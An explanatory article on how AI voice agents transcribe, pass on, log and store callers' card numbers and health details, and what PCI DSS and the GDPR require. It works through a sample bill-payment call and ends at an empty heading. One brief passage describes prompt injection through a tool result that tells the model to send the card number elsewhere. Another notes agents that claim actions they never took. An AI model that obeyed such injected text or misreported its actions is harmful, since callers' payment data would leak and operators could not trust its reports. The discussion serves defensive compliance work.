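# Keeping sensitive data out of AI voice agents' context, logs and training data

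## How a voice agent handles a call and where copies of speech are kept

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation by phone. It uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to decide what to say and do. Companies use these agents to answer customer calls and to place calls. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well voice agents handle calls from bank customers, mentions banks that route card-service requests through them and clinics that use them for intake and reminders. Callers tell the agents what they would tell a clerk, including card numbers, addresses and illnesses. A voice agent has to turn this speech into data to work, while a clerk could listen without making a record. Several companies may handle that data before the call is over.

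For example, someone calls an electricity supplier to pay a €120 bill and reads out a card number, 4111 1111 1111 1111, and the security code, 123. (Payment companies publish this card number for testing. It has the right length and passes the arithmetic check that real card numbers pass, but it isn't linked to any account.) The caller then asks for priority service, which gives vulnerable households extra help in a power cut, and gives home dialysis as the reason. In this treatment, a machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed.

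### The chain of separate parts

The older of the two main designs for voice agents, the cascade, turns speech into text, generates a text answer and turns that answer into speech. Vapi is a company that rents out a platform for such agents. *Core Models*, part of its documentation, describes the platform as a layer over three exchangeable modules: a transcriber, a model and a voice.

The caller's voice first reaches a telephone provider such as Twilio or Telnyx, which connects the public phone network to the internet and passes the audio on as a data stream. A speech recognition service from a company such as Deepgram, Google or AssemblyAI then transcribes the audio while the caller is still talking. Spoken digits usually appear in the transcript as numerals. According to *TwiML™ Voice*, Twilio's reference for a service that links phone calls to AI applications, the default setting with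 Deepgram puts numbers, dates and addresses in their conventional written form.

Software also has to decide when the caller has finished, which it does partly by waiting for silence. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that negotiated freight prices. Two were cascades, and their silence detectors needed pauses of only 0.2 and 0.55 seconds, with another program to judge whether the speaker had finished. People tend to read card numbers in groups of four and pause after each group, so the number may reach the model in pieces over several turns.

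A card number may also be transcribed incorrectly. The two cascades had error rates of 6.03 and 4.93 percent over all words, but 13.01 and 12.61 percent on spoken amounts. One speaker recorded all the lines, in Spanish, and none contained a card number, so these figures do not apply directly to callers reading out card numbers, but numbers are clearly harder to transcribe. A card number with one wrong digit fails the arithmetic check, so a program that looks only for valid card numbers would miss it, even though fifteen of its sixteen digits are correct.

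The transcript then goes to the language model, run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another company. At each turn, the service sends the model the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new utterance, according to *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026). These and any tool results make up the model's context. If the caller reads out the card number in the fourth of ten turns, the model therefore receives it seven times unless the software removes it from the history.

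The model needs tools to do anything besides talk. A tool is a function in another computer system, and the model uses it by writing its name and arguments. In the electricity call, the model might write one tool call to take the payment, with 120, the card number and 123 as arguments, and another to register the household for priority service, with "home dialysis" as the reason. The supplier's software runs both and returns the results, which become part of the context. These results can include facts that the caller never mentioned. For example, Meyer and colleagues built a test agent called Riley, a card-support representative at a fictional bank. Riley looks up the customer's record to check the caller's answers, so the name, address and phone number on file may enter the context even when the caller is an impostor.

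In the last step, a speech synthesis provider such as ElevenLabs, Cartesia, Amazon or Google turns the reply into sound. If the agent reads the card number back to confirm it, that provider receives the digits too.

Separate software connects these parts. A company can run an open-source framework such as Pipecat or LiveKit Agents on its own machines, or rent a platform such as Vapi or Retell. Twilio offers a middle option. It runs the phone line, speech recognition and speech synthesis (the last two through suppliers such as Deepgram and ElevenLabs) and sends only text to the company's application. If a company uses a different outside firm for the line, the recognition, the model, the voice and the platform, five outside firms are involved in handling a single bill payment.

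### The model that receives the sound itself

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without needing a text step in between. OpenAI and Google both sell such models. In the sequence that OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes, the caller's audio arrives in small chunks in an input audio buffer, a holding area on the server. When the caller stops speaking, the server adds the buffer's contents to the conversation as a new item. The model then generates a spoken reply, which also becomes an item. Tool calls work much as they do in a cascade, with the arguments written as text.

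Many companies also want a written record, which they get from a separate speech recognition model running alongside the speech model. OpenAI cautions that this transcript is only a rough guide and may differ from the speech model's interpretation. If a developer deletes a card number from the transcript, the audio of the caller reading it out is still in the speech model's context. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide to choosing between designs, recommends the cascade to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages.

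GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026), instead splits the work between two models. A voice model handles the talking, and can listen while it speaks. It hands reasoning and tool use to a second model, the backend. OpenAI's service can pass the conversation to the backend automatically, in which case both models may receive the card number, or the customer's application can prepare each request, in which case its developers can leave the number out. Popoca Moran and colleagues chose the automatic route for the third agent in their comparison, and the token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads) confirmed that the backend received the instructions and the conversation. At least on these recordings, this agent captured numbers most accurately, with an error of only 2.86 percent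 on spoken amounts, although its design offers fewer points at which to remove a number.

A telephone provider can connect a call directly to GPT-Live, while the supplier's application receives transcripts and events over a second connection. That connection also carries an event for each key press, including the digit, so entering a card number on the keypad does not by itself keep it from the application.

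Voice agents in production include cascades, speech-to-speech models and mixtures of the two, according to Meyer and colleagues. Four of the eleven agents they tested in July 2026 were speech-to-speech models, which used the same five tools as the rest. The account in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (March 2026) is now out of date. It described the cascade as the design of all production voice agents and noted that, until recently, openly available speech models could not call tools.

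### Where the words come to rest

Both designs leave copies of speech, and most of these are unrelated to the model. The table traces the electricity call through both designs.

| Place | What the call can leave there | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio buffer | A short stretch of sound, including the card number as the caller reads it | Telephone provider, recognition service or speech-model provider |
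| Recording | The whole call as sound, with the caller's voice | Platform, telephone provider or electricity supplier |
| Transcript | Every word as searchable text | Platform or electricity supplier |
| Context | Instructions, the conversation so far, tool results | Model provider, and the software that assembles it |
| Tool call | €120, the card number and 123; "home dialysis" | Electricity supplier and its payment company |
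| Trace | A step-by-step record of what the agent received, produced and sent to tools | Developers, platform or a monitoring service |
| Model provider's log | Prompts and replies, for detecting misuse | Model provider |
| Call summary | "Paid €120, on home dialysis, wants priority service" | Customer database |
| Backup | A second copy of any stored item above | Electricity supplier or its cloud company |
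| Training set | Recordings or transcripts, selected for training a later model | Whoever trains the model |

Many of these copies are made by default. Under the default settings described in Vapi's *Data Flow*, Vapi stores the recording, the full transcript, a detailed log of each component and the results of automatic call analysis. Customers can have these sent to their own storage instead. Vapi keeps its internal system logs in either case, though it describes their content as infrastructure data.

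The trace is the copy that outsiders are least likely to think of, but developers have a good reason to want it. An agent can tell the caller "your card is frozen" without having frozen anything, and the only way to catch this is to compare its words with its tool calls. Meyer and colleagues graded 3,300 test calls this way, using records of the speech, the tool arguments and the database rows that came back. OpenAI likewise advises developers to save the audio, events and tool results when they evaluate an agent. Saving all this is harmless when the callers are invented, but in the electricity call it would put the card number in the trace at least twice, once as speech and once as a tool argument. Some of this logging starts with sample code, such as OpenAI's example program for answering phone calls, which logs every event it receives.

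Summaries and handover notes are easy to overlook because they are short. When an agent passes a call to a human, it can attach a note about the conversation so far. Twilio tells developers not to put card data in its handover field because it does not treat that field as containing card data.

The electricity supplier does not control every copy, either. Some callers now use software to make the call. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot, an assistant for paying subscribers, calls businesses, waits on hold, negotiates bills and produces live transcripts. Such a call leaves a second set of records at the caller's end.

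### The kinds of data and the two sets of rules

How a company must treat a copy depends on what is in it. A company may store the card number if it makes the number unreadable. A merchant may not store the security code after the payment is authorized, because the card industry classes it as sensitive authentication data, along with PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe. The caller's name, address and €120 bill are ordinary personal data. The caller's home dialysis is health data, for which European law has stricter rules. Even a "priority service" flag in the customer database can suggest illness or disability.

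*ToolMinimize* (2026) presents a program that removes unnecessary personal details from tool calls, and it sorts data along similar lines. Phone numbers and account numbers fall under the GDPR's general definition of personal data in Article 4, and medical conditions under the special categories of Article 9. But the paper gives all of them its top sensitivity score of four, so the legal distinction is a poor guide to how much harm a leak would do.

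A recording of an identifiable caller is personal data whatever the caller talks about. It becomes specially protected biometric data only when someone processes it to uniquely identify a person, as a bank does when it checks a caller against a stored voiceprint. A caller's voice also conveys mood, which a plain transcript mostly loses. Vapi runs a detector that estimates the caller's emotional tone and passes the result to the language model, without storing it.

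PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is a set of security rules for everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. It is not a law, but card brands and banks require any business that wants to take cards to accept it by contract. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard and publishes guidance on it, but the card brands and the acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants, enforce it through their own compliance programs. The Council's main guidance on phone payments, *Protecting Telephone-Based Payment Card Data* (2018), was written with human agents in mind. In its example of a call center, the customer reads the card details to an employee and the call recorder stores them. The Council warns that an attacker could trivially convert such audio into searchable data, and a cascade does this itself on every call.

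The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law that has applied since May 2018. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person and nearly everything a company can do with it, so live speech recognition counts as processing even if nobody keeps the result. The electricity supplier here is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. The processors are the companies that handle the data on its behalf, usually the platform, the recognition service and the model provider. Each member state has a data protection authority, such as the CNIL in France, which investigates complaints and can impose fines. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue. Since a card number relates to a person, the GDPR applies to it alongside PCI DSS, and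 complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other.

### Receiving, storing and training

An AI system can "have" a caller's data in three different senses: the model received it during the call, software saved it, or the model was trained on it. When a caller reads out a card number, the model receives it as part of its context. This does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that are set during training and used to produce every reply. After the session ends, the next caller cannot get the card number out of the model unless software has saved the old conversation and put it into the new context.

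What is stored, and for how long, depends on the settings of each service that handles the call. OpenAI says it keeps no misuse logs or other customer content from its service for transcribing audio files. For speech-to-speech calls, it keeps misuse logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. It doesn't train on data from either service unless the customer opts in, a policy it has applied to its developer services since March 2023.

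Stored calls affect a model only if someone gathers them into a data set and uses it to adjust the model's weights. The model may then reproduce pieces of those calls, and deleting the original recordings does not remove them from the model. A provider's promise not to train covers only the provider's own models. The electricity supplier could still fine-tune a model for its own phone line, which means training an existing model further on new examples, using a year of transcripts that include mentions of dialysis and card numbers. OpenAI also sells fine-tuning, and it keeps the files customers upload for it until they delete them or set them to expire.

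## What payment card rules require when software listens

Before a company can follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), it has to work out which systems, people and suppliers the standard covers, which the card industry calls the scope. Version 4.0.1, published by the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2024, explains how to do this. It became the only active version at the end of 2024, according to PCI SSC's blog post *Just Published*.

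### How far the scope reaches

The payment card rules cover any system, person or process that stores, processes or transmits card data. They also cover any system with an unrestricted connection to one that does, and anything else that could affect the security of the data. They apply regardless of the number of payments. The table applies them to the electricity call, in which the caller reads out a card number and the security code 123.

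| Component | What it does with the card details | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone provider | Carries the call, and may also stream, record or transcribe it | Only if it does more than supply the line |
| Speech recognition service | Receives the digits as sound and returns them as text | Yes |
| Model provider | Receives the digits in the context and writes them into the payment tool call | Yes |
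| Agent platform | Passes sound and text between the other components, and usually stores both | Yes |
| Recorder | Stores the digits as sound | Yes, unless something blocks them before they reach it |
| Register of households with priority service | Nothing | Depends on how well the supplier isolates it |

The telephone provider is the hardest party to classify as in or out of scope. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to VoIP?*, a 2012 FAQ entry on internet telephony, puts an incoming call in a company's scope only when it reaches the company's own infrastructure, because the company can't control how its customers phone. A carrier that supplies only the connection has no duties under PCI DSS. The Council's 2018 phone guidance is less clear about SIP trunks, which are phone lines delivered over the internet. It lists them among the in-scope services in one place,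 but states elsewhere that a carrier providing only these lines may have no responsibilities. A provider that records or transcribes the call, as Twilio can, is in scope under either reading.

With a rented voice agent, another company's equipment usually receives the call. The Council advises treating that equipment and everything after it as in scope, including the whole chain from speech recognition to speech synthesis.

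The 2018 guidance predates today's voice agents, but it covers their closest equivalent, automated phone menus that recognize spoken card numbers. Call centers use these menus to keep card data away from employees. The employee transfers the caller to the menu, which takes the payment, so fewer of the requirements apply to the employee and their computer. The menu system itself is still subject to the requirements. A voice agent does the work of both the employee and the menu, so a company that lets it take spoken card numbers doesn't get this reduction in requirements.

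Systems that never receive the card number can still be in scope. The agent in the electricity call also writes to the register of households with priority service. To keep the register out of scope, the supplier would have to isolate it so well that an attacker who took it over still couldn't affect the security of the card data. This is hard to do with an agent's tools, because whatever a tool returns goes into the context. If the card number is in the same context, an attacker who controls the register could return text that instructs the model to send the number somewhere, a technique known as prompt injection.

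Callers also give card numbers without being asked. An agent that only takes reports of power cuts will eventually get a caller who tries to pay a bill. When a company receives card data through a channel not meant for it, PCI SSC says the company can either bring the channel into scope and secure it, or securely delete the data and take measures to prevent a recurrence. The second option is awkward on a phone line because the agent can ask callers not to read out card numbers, but once a caller has done so, the digits have already passed through several companies' systems.

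### Duties towards the other companies in the chain

The electricity supplier remains responsible for its own compliance whichever firms it hires. Under requirement 12.8, it must vet each service provider that handles card data or could affect the data's security, sign an agreement with the provider, and establish which requirements each is responsible for. It must also check the provider's compliance status at least once a year.

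Requirement 12.8 does not oblige the provider to comply with PCI DSS. But where a provider's service may affect the security of card data, the relevant requirements become part of the supplier's own assessment, and they count as met only if the provider shows that it meets them. If a model provider offers no such evidence, those requirements are not met in the assessment of any customer that sends it card numbers.

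The supplier also needs to know which services a provider's assessment covered. A model provider might have a valid assessment that covers its billing systems but not the systems that receive prompts. If Twilio handles speech recognition through Deepgram, the supplier has to find out whether Twilio's evidence also covers Deepgram's service.

Encryption rarely takes card data in voice calls out of the scope of payment card rules. A company that only stores encrypted backups and has no access to the keys can exclude that data from its scope. Speech recognition services and language models have to process the digits unencrypted, so their providers cannot exclude them this way.

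### What a company may keep

The strictest storage rule concerns the security code. Under requirement 3.3.1, a merchant may not store sensitive authentication data after authorization, even if it encrypts the data or holds no card numbers. Authorization is complete when the merchant receives the bank's response, so the ban also applies after a declined payment. PCI SSC lets companies design their own controls for many requirements if those controls achieve the stated objective, but not for 3.3.1. Card issuers are exempt where they need the data to provide their issuing services, so a bank's own agent may be allowed to keep data that the electricity supplier's agent can't.

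PCI SSC says assessors should look for leftover codes in places such as debugging and error logs, history files, trace files, databases, cloud storage and memory dumps (copies of a computer's memory that it may write to disk after a crash). Most of the copies from the electricity call are in one of these categories, including the trace and the model provider's misuse log, which may still contain the code weeks after the bank has answered.

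A company that stores the code electronically before authorization has to encrypt it (requirement 3.3.2, mandatory since 31 March 2025). The card brands and acquirers decide whether the company may store it then. A platform that saves each line of the transcript to a database during the call is storing the code before authorization, probably without anyone having asked the card brands or acquirers.

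The company may keep the card number, but under requirement 3.5.1 it must make the number unreadable wherever it is stored, including in backups and troubleshooting logs. It can do this with strong encryption, by deleting some of the digits, or by replacing the number with a payment token or a keyed hash, which is a fingerprint calculated from the number with a secret key. Encrypting a server's whole disk is not enough by itself. The server decrypts the disk automatically for anyone logged in, so a developer who opens the transcript still sees all sixteen digits. If a platform provider says it encrypts data "at rest", the company therefore needs to ask how. Under requirement 3.4.1, staff without a business reason to see more may see on screen no more than the last four digits and the first few, which identify the issuing bank.

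Under Requirement 3.2, the company may keep card data only where it needs to and for as short a time as possible, and then has to delete it irreversibly. If the data is in cloud storage, the company has to delete the copies in every region.

The requirement numbers in the 2018 phone guidance no longer match those in the current standard, version 4.0.1. The guidance cites requirement 3.2 for sensitive authentication data and 3.4 for making card numbers unreadable. Those rules are now in 3.3 and 3.5, while 3.2 now covers retention and 3.4 covers the display of card numbers.

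### Recordings that nobody can search

Local law requires some companies to keep call recordings for years, and some of those recordings contain security codes. The PCI Security Standards Council's 2018 guidance allows an exception for such companies if they cannot remove the codes. The company has to give a detailed justification, assess the risk at least once a year and submit its case to its acquirer or the card brand, which may reject it. It also has to make sure that the codes are not "able to be queried", which means that they cannot be "retrieved through use of a search tool" or produced by a computer system in response to one or more instructions.

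The Council's examples of such instructions include searches by data format, data mining and decryption, so encrypting the recordings is not enough. The Council suggests moving them from the recording system to storage with no network connection, locking that storage away, requiring two people to open it, and retrieving one call at a time.

PCI SSC's current FAQ entry, *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?*, classes a code left in any digital recording after authorization as a violation of requirement 3.3.1. In 2018, the Council had written that storing codes in recordings "may be permissible" if nobody can data-mine them. Under the current entry, a company with a legitimate technical or business reason for not deleting a code should have compensating controls (substitute safeguards for a requirement it can't meet as written) that prevent queries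 of the recordings. The requirement contains no exception for audio, and guidance cannot change the standard, so a company that relies on these controls depends on its acquirer's agreement.

Automatic transcription removes most of the exception. The transcript fails the test because anyone with access can search the electricity call for "security code" and find 123 beside it. The Council also wrote the exception for audio, so a code in a transcript is ordinary stored data, which the company must delete as soon as the bank approves or declines the payment.

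Audio on a connected system is a closer case, but the Council's wording gives little support to the argument that untranscribed recordings can't be searched. Its test includes sets of instructions, and transcribing a folder of recordings and then searching the text is a set of two. In its decryption example, the Council treats encrypted data as open to queries, even though that data also needs converting before anyone can read it. A call center in 2018 might at least have owned no transcription software, but a company with a cascade runs it on every call, often on the same platform that stores the recordings.

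Recordings on a disconnected disk in a safe should still comply, because no search tool can reach them. But the safe protects little if a transcript, trace or call summary containing the card security code stays online. The company also relies entirely on the lock and the two people with access, since anyone who gets the disk can use software to transcribe the whole archive.

Transcription also weakens the justification for keeping the codes, because the exception is meant for companies that cannot delete them. Speech recognition software can usually report when each word occurs in the recording, so a program that finds 123 in the text can also find the audio to silence. It will miss some codes, but a company that already has this software will still struggle to convince an acquirer that deletion is impossible, especially as PCI SSC expects companies to switch on technology for suppressing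 or redacting audio where it exists. The electricity supplier would have a better argument if it could show that a law requires it to keep unaltered recordings, because local law takes precedence over PCI DSS.

This is one interpretation of the rules, and an acquirer could read them differently. The 2018 guidance mentions transcription mainly as a feature of voice analytics, software for monitoring call center staff, and advises careful control of such tools wherever card data is present. It doesn't address a company whose own AI agent transcribes every call in real time.

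### Pausing the recorder

A common way to keep codes out of recordings is pause-and-resume, in which the recorder stops while the caller gives the card details and starts again afterwards. Either an employee presses a button, or software pauses the recording when the employee clicks the payment field.

According to the PCI Security Standards Council, both versions can fail. With the manual version, employees forget to pause, which leaves the code in the recording, or forget to restart, which loses part of a call that the company may have to keep by law. The automatic version depends on the employee taking the right steps in the right order, and fails if those steps can be bypassed. The Council therefore recommends checking recordings for card data regularly, preferably every week.

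Even when pause-and-resume works perfectly, it removes only the recorder and its storage from scope. The employee still hears every digit, so the employee, their computer and the phone system all stay in scope.

Pausing the recorder protects even less when the listener is a model. The caller's voice still goes to the speech recognition service, and the digits still enter the model's context. The transcript and the trace also continue unless developers have built a pause for each. An employee who hears a security code may have forgotten it by the next call, but these records stay until someone deletes them.

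Pausing the recording in time is also a problem. A voice agent has no payment field to click, so its developers need another trigger. They could pause it when the agent asks for the card number, but a caller might give the number before being asked, as in "I'd like to pay my bill, the card number is 4111". If the digits themselves are the trigger, the recorder captures the first ones before the software recognizes a card number.

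### When memory counts as storage

A model must have a security code in its context before it can put the code into a tool call. The provider is in scope whether holding the code there briefly counts as storage or processing, but the ban in 3.3.1 and the encryption rule in 3.3.2 apply only if it counts as storage.

Before authorization, the only sensible reading is that a card security code in the model's context is being processed, not stored. If it counted as stored, the company would have to encrypt it there, and the model could not read it.

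In a note added in version 4.0.1, PCI SSC accepts that a company may briefly store sensitive authentication data after authorization in non-persistent memory, such as RAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off (*PCI DSS v4.0 to v.4.0.1 Summary of Changes*, 2024). The company needs a legitimate business reason, has to make sure that the memory stays non-persistent, and has to remove the data as soon as the reason has passed. The word "store" suggests that PCI SSC regards data in memory as stored, at least after authorization. The note is good practice and not a requirement, but it is the closest thing in the standard to a rule for a model's context.

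The electricity call would not meet its conditions. The caller pays first and then asks for priority service. Unless the software removes the code from the history, the model receives it again with every turn about home dialysis, when the payment is complete and there is no business reason to send it. Developers can prevent this by deleting the code from the history as soon as the payment tool returns its result. With a speech-to-speech model, this means deleting the audio as well as the transcript line.

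They have much less control over the provider's servers. In a live session with a speech-to-speech model, the provider holds the conversation, and its customer may have no way to check whether the session exists only in RAM, whether a server saves part of it to disk to speed up later turns, or what data would remain after a crash. The storage rules don't address any of this. They refer to databases, logs, files and memory, so companies have to work out which category a model's context falls under. A supplier that wants to rely on the note would need the provider to answer these questions in writing, and should ask its acquirer whether the answers are good enough.

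### The Council's advice on AI

The Council has also published two documents about AI, and neither adds a requirement. The first, AI Principles (September 2025), sorts its advice into what AI systems must be, should not be, should be and may be. The only "must" restates companies' existing obligation to deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with whichever PCI standards apply, however hard it is to see how the systems work.

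The Council advises companies not to entrust unprotected card data to AI systems, which is the "should not" that matters most for voice agents. Its reasons are that AI systems have revealed sensitive information, sometimes without anyone trying to extract it, and that the company may not fully control where the data goes. The Council also wants this data kept out of training sets. A company whose agent takes spoken card numbers goes against the advice on every payment call, although it can still comply with PCI DSS if it meets all the requirements.

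For agents that need to handle payments, the Council suggests payment tokens, single-use card numbers or card numbers with some digits removed. A caller with an ordinary plastic card can give only the full number, so something other than the model has to receive it first.

The Council also advises companies to treat an AI system as a possible "malicious insider" when analyzing threats and rehearsing incident response. In its 2018 guidance, the Council similarly described employees as the highest risk to card data and recommended background checks and training for those who hear it. Companies can't run background checks on a model, but the nearest equivalents in the AI Principles are testing before and throughout deployment, limiting access to what the task needs, and having a simple way to switch the system off.

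The second document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, appeared in October 2026. According to the Council's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), the document is not mandatory, and the standard takes precedence wherever the two differ. The document includes a diagram for deciding which AI systems are in PCI DSS scope. The diagram is also advisory, but the standard's scope rules are binding and apply to a language model as they do to any other software that processes card data.

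*PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the recommendation that companies should give each AI system only the access and abilities its task requires, and should enforce these limits with independent controls such as network isolation. For a voice agent, instructing the model never to repeat a card number is therefore not enough. Companies should also keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes hosting, integrations, and policies on data use and retention. An electricity supplier with such an inventory would know about the model provider's 30-day log before an assessor asked about it.

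The Council describes two ways to supervise AI systems. A person can approve each task, or the system can carry out permitted actions under monitoring, with the company deciding in advance what should trigger a shutdown and how to reverse mistakes. The Council's recommendation with the largest practical effect applies to agents with access to cleartext card data, which is data that has not been encrypted or disguised. It calls for explicit human approval of any action that involves this data.

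In the electricity call, submitting the payment is such an action. If the supplier followed the advice, an employee would have to approve each payment while the caller waited. The caller's "yes, pay the €120" is probably not enough, because the Council wants a suitable person to take responsibility for what the system does, and the caller cannot know where the agent sends the card number. Keeping an employee on standby for every payment would use up much of what the supplier saves by automating its calls. The supplier may ignore the recommendation, since it is only advice, and the recommendation no longer applies if the supplier keeps the full card number away from the model.

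## What GDPR data minimization requires of a listening agent

The GDPR applies to the whole electricity call, including the caller's address and the remark about home dialysis, while the payment card rules apply only to the few seconds when the caller reads out the card number and security code. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles that the company has to apply to each thing it does with the data, rather than a list of data it may never store. Purpose limitation means the company decides why it wants the data before collecting it, and doesn't later use it for an incompatible purpose. Data minimization means the data is adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for that purpose. Storage limitation means the company deletes the data, or makes it anonymous, once it is no longer needed for that purpose.

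The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* cover the assistants in smartphones, cars and smart speakers. They predate voice agents that use large language models, but the assistants they describe work much like a cascade.

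The EDPB guidelines' advice on consent doesn't carry over easily to ordinary phone calls. The guidelines often call for consent because the e-Privacy Directive, an EU law, protects information stored on people's own devices, and a smart speaker's provider reads data from such a device. An electricity supplier that answers a phone call doesn't read data from the caller's device, so it can probably rely on other legal grounds more often.

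### Four uses of the same call

Article 6 requires every use of personal data to have one of six legal bases. These include consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation and the company's legitimate interests, which count only if the person's own interests don't outweigh them. The table applies this rule to four ways the electricity supplier might use the call.

| Purpose | What the supplier needs | Likely legal basis | When the need ends |
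|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the caller | Account, amount, card details, need for priority service | Contract; health data also needs an exemption under Article 9 | At the end of the call, apart from the payment record and the register entry |
| Proving what was agreed | Date, account, amount, the caller's agreement, the bank's response | Legal obligation for tax records, otherwise legitimate interests | When the period for tax records or disputes runs out |
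| Quality control | A sample of calls without names, card details or health data | Legitimate interests | When reviewers have checked the sample |
| Fraud checks | Phone number, results of identity questions, failed payments | Legitimate interests; voiceprints also need explicit consent | When the records are too old to help detect fraud |

The first use is the easiest to justify. The EDPB accepts the contract as the legal basis for capturing a request, transcribing it, interpreting it, looking up what the answer requires and speaking the reply. That basis applies if the caller is the supplier's customer. A daughter who pays her father's bill has no contract with the supplier, so the supplier would need another basis for processing her data, probably legitimate interests.

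"Necessary" is a stricter test than "useful", so the supplier has to ask whether it could achieve the same purpose with less data. To take the €120, the agent needs to know which account to credit, but not the customer's payment history. When the agent checks the caller's address, the lookup tool could return "match" or "no match" instead of the address itself. The EDPB recommends deleting the personal data once the agent has carried out a request, unless the company has a valid legal basis for keeping it for a specific purpose. Taking a payment therefore doesn't justify keeping a recording of the conversation.

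Proof is a better reason, but it justifies keeping only part of the call. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone buys a television by voice and later asks the company to delete their data. The company may keep evidence of the purchase where tax law requires it, but only the minimum, and it needs a separate legal basis to use that evidence for anything else. For the €120 bill, the payment record would usually be enough. If callers often dispute that they agreed to a payment, the supplier could also keep the few seconds in which the agent asks and the caller says yes, but this would not justify keeping the part about dialysis, which is not evidence of the payment.

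### Why quality control rarely justifies recording everything

Many companies announce at the start of a call that they record it for quality purposes. Their contract with the customer is a weak legal basis for this. The EDPB doesn't generally accept it for improving a service, because the customer signed up for the service as it is. The company usually has to rely on legitimate interests instead, and then has to show that it needs the recordings.

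The supplier needs only a sample of calls to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent takes 200,000 calls a month and mishandles 3 percent of them. A random sample of 1,000 calls would normally give an estimate between 2 and 4 percent. Storing the other 199,000 would make the estimate more precise but would barely change how the supplier manages the agent.

Rare, serious mistakes are a better argument for recording every call. If the agent falsely confirms a payment in one call in 20,000, or ten calls a month, the sample has only about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. But the supplier can look for these mistakes without storing every call for long. As soon as a call ends, software can compare the agent's words with the payment tool's result and keep the call only if they differ. The check still processes every caller's data, so it needs a legal basis, but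 it leaves far fewer calls in storage.

Complaints are harder to deal with, because the supplier can't know in advance which callers will complain. If most complaints arrive within a few weeks, it could reasonably keep all calls for that long. It should then state that the purpose is handling complaints, base the period on its own complaint figures, and keep the quality team from using the archive for its own work.

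The EDPB suggests that companies ask whether they need all recordings or all transcripts, and whether they still need the audio once they have stored a transcript. A supplier checking its speech recognition needs some audio to test the transcripts against. For most other purposes the transcript is enough, and it reveals less about the speaker. Human reviewers should receive only the data they strictly need, with names replaced by codes, under a contract that forbids them from identifying anyone.

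Article 25 requires the controller to build these limits into the system and to make the most restrictive settings the default. By the EDPB's standard, a privacy-friendly assistant would store neither voice data nor a list of executed commands by default. Vapi falls short of this because it keeps the recording and the transcript by default. A supplier that rents such a platform is responsible for changing the settings, even though it didn't choose them.

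### Health data

Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data unless one of its exemptions applies, and having a contract with the person isn't one of them. The supplier therefore needs an exemption to process information about the dialysis, as well as a legal basis under Article 6. National law may provide one, for example if it obliges electricity companies to protect people who depend on medical equipment. Otherwise the supplier will usually need explicit consent.

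Getting that consent is difficult on a live call. By the time the agent asks whether it may record the reason, the caller may already have stated it, in which case the speech recognition service and the model provider have received it too. The agent should therefore ask beforehand. It could explain that priority service involves storing a note about medical needs, ask whether the caller agrees, and only then ask which of a few categories applies. "Depends on electrical medical equipment" is enough for most of the supplier's decisions. The supplier may also need to know how many hours the household can manage without power, but it doesn't need to know about the kidney failure.

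The caller also can't normally give explicit consent for someone else. If the patient is the caller's husband, the supplier would have to contact him separately or rely on national law.

The supplier must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the EDPB accepts voice data as proof. The supplier could use this as an excuse to keep the whole recording, but a clip of the agent's question and the caller's "yes" proves the same thing.

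Some callers will mention an illness unprompted, perhaps to explain why a payment is late. For accidental recordings, such as those a smart speaker makes when it mishears its wake-up word, the EDPB advises checking for a valid legal basis for each purpose and otherwise deleting the data. The same approach makes sense here. Recording the reason for a late payment doesn't require naming the illness, so the agent's software should leave it out of the call summary and the supplier should delete it from the transcript.

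### When a voice becomes biometric data

Article 9 covers a caller's voice only when a company uses it to identify the caller uniquely, but the EDPB's guidelines are confusing on this point. One paragraph describes voice data as "inherently biometric personal data", which suggests that every recording qualifies. A footnote instead treats voices like photographs, which the GDPR counts as biometric data only when they are processed with specific technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. The footnote fits the law better, because the definition in Article 4(14) requires "specific technical processing".

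Recording or transcribing the electricity call therefore doesn't bring the caller's voice under Article 9, but comparing the caller's voiceprint (a numerical model of the voice) with the one on file does. Software that only labels the voices in a recording as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" is a less certain case. It also measures voices, but if it deletes the measurements afterwards and never links them to a person, the supplier can argue that it isn't identifying anyone.

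The EDPB considers explicit consent the only exemption that seems to apply to recognizing users by voice. The company also has to offer another way to prove identity, since consent isn't freely given if the user has no alternative. The EDPB wants recognition to start only when the user asks for or agrees to it, not run constantly on every voice in the room. Otherwise the software may process the voiceprints of people who know nothing about it, such as a relative talking in the background.

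These conditions make it hard to use voiceprints for fraud checks. A supplier might want to compare every caller with the stored voiceprints of known fraudsters, but the fraudsters won't consent, and honest callers would have to agree before the comparison. Without a national law that permits such a list, it is hard to see which exemption would cover this use. The EDPB also recommends creating, storing and matching voiceprints only on the user's own device. A company that receives an ordinary phone call can't do this, because it receives only the sound. It can avoid voiceprints by checking the phone number and sending a code to the customer's app.

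### The Budapest Bank case

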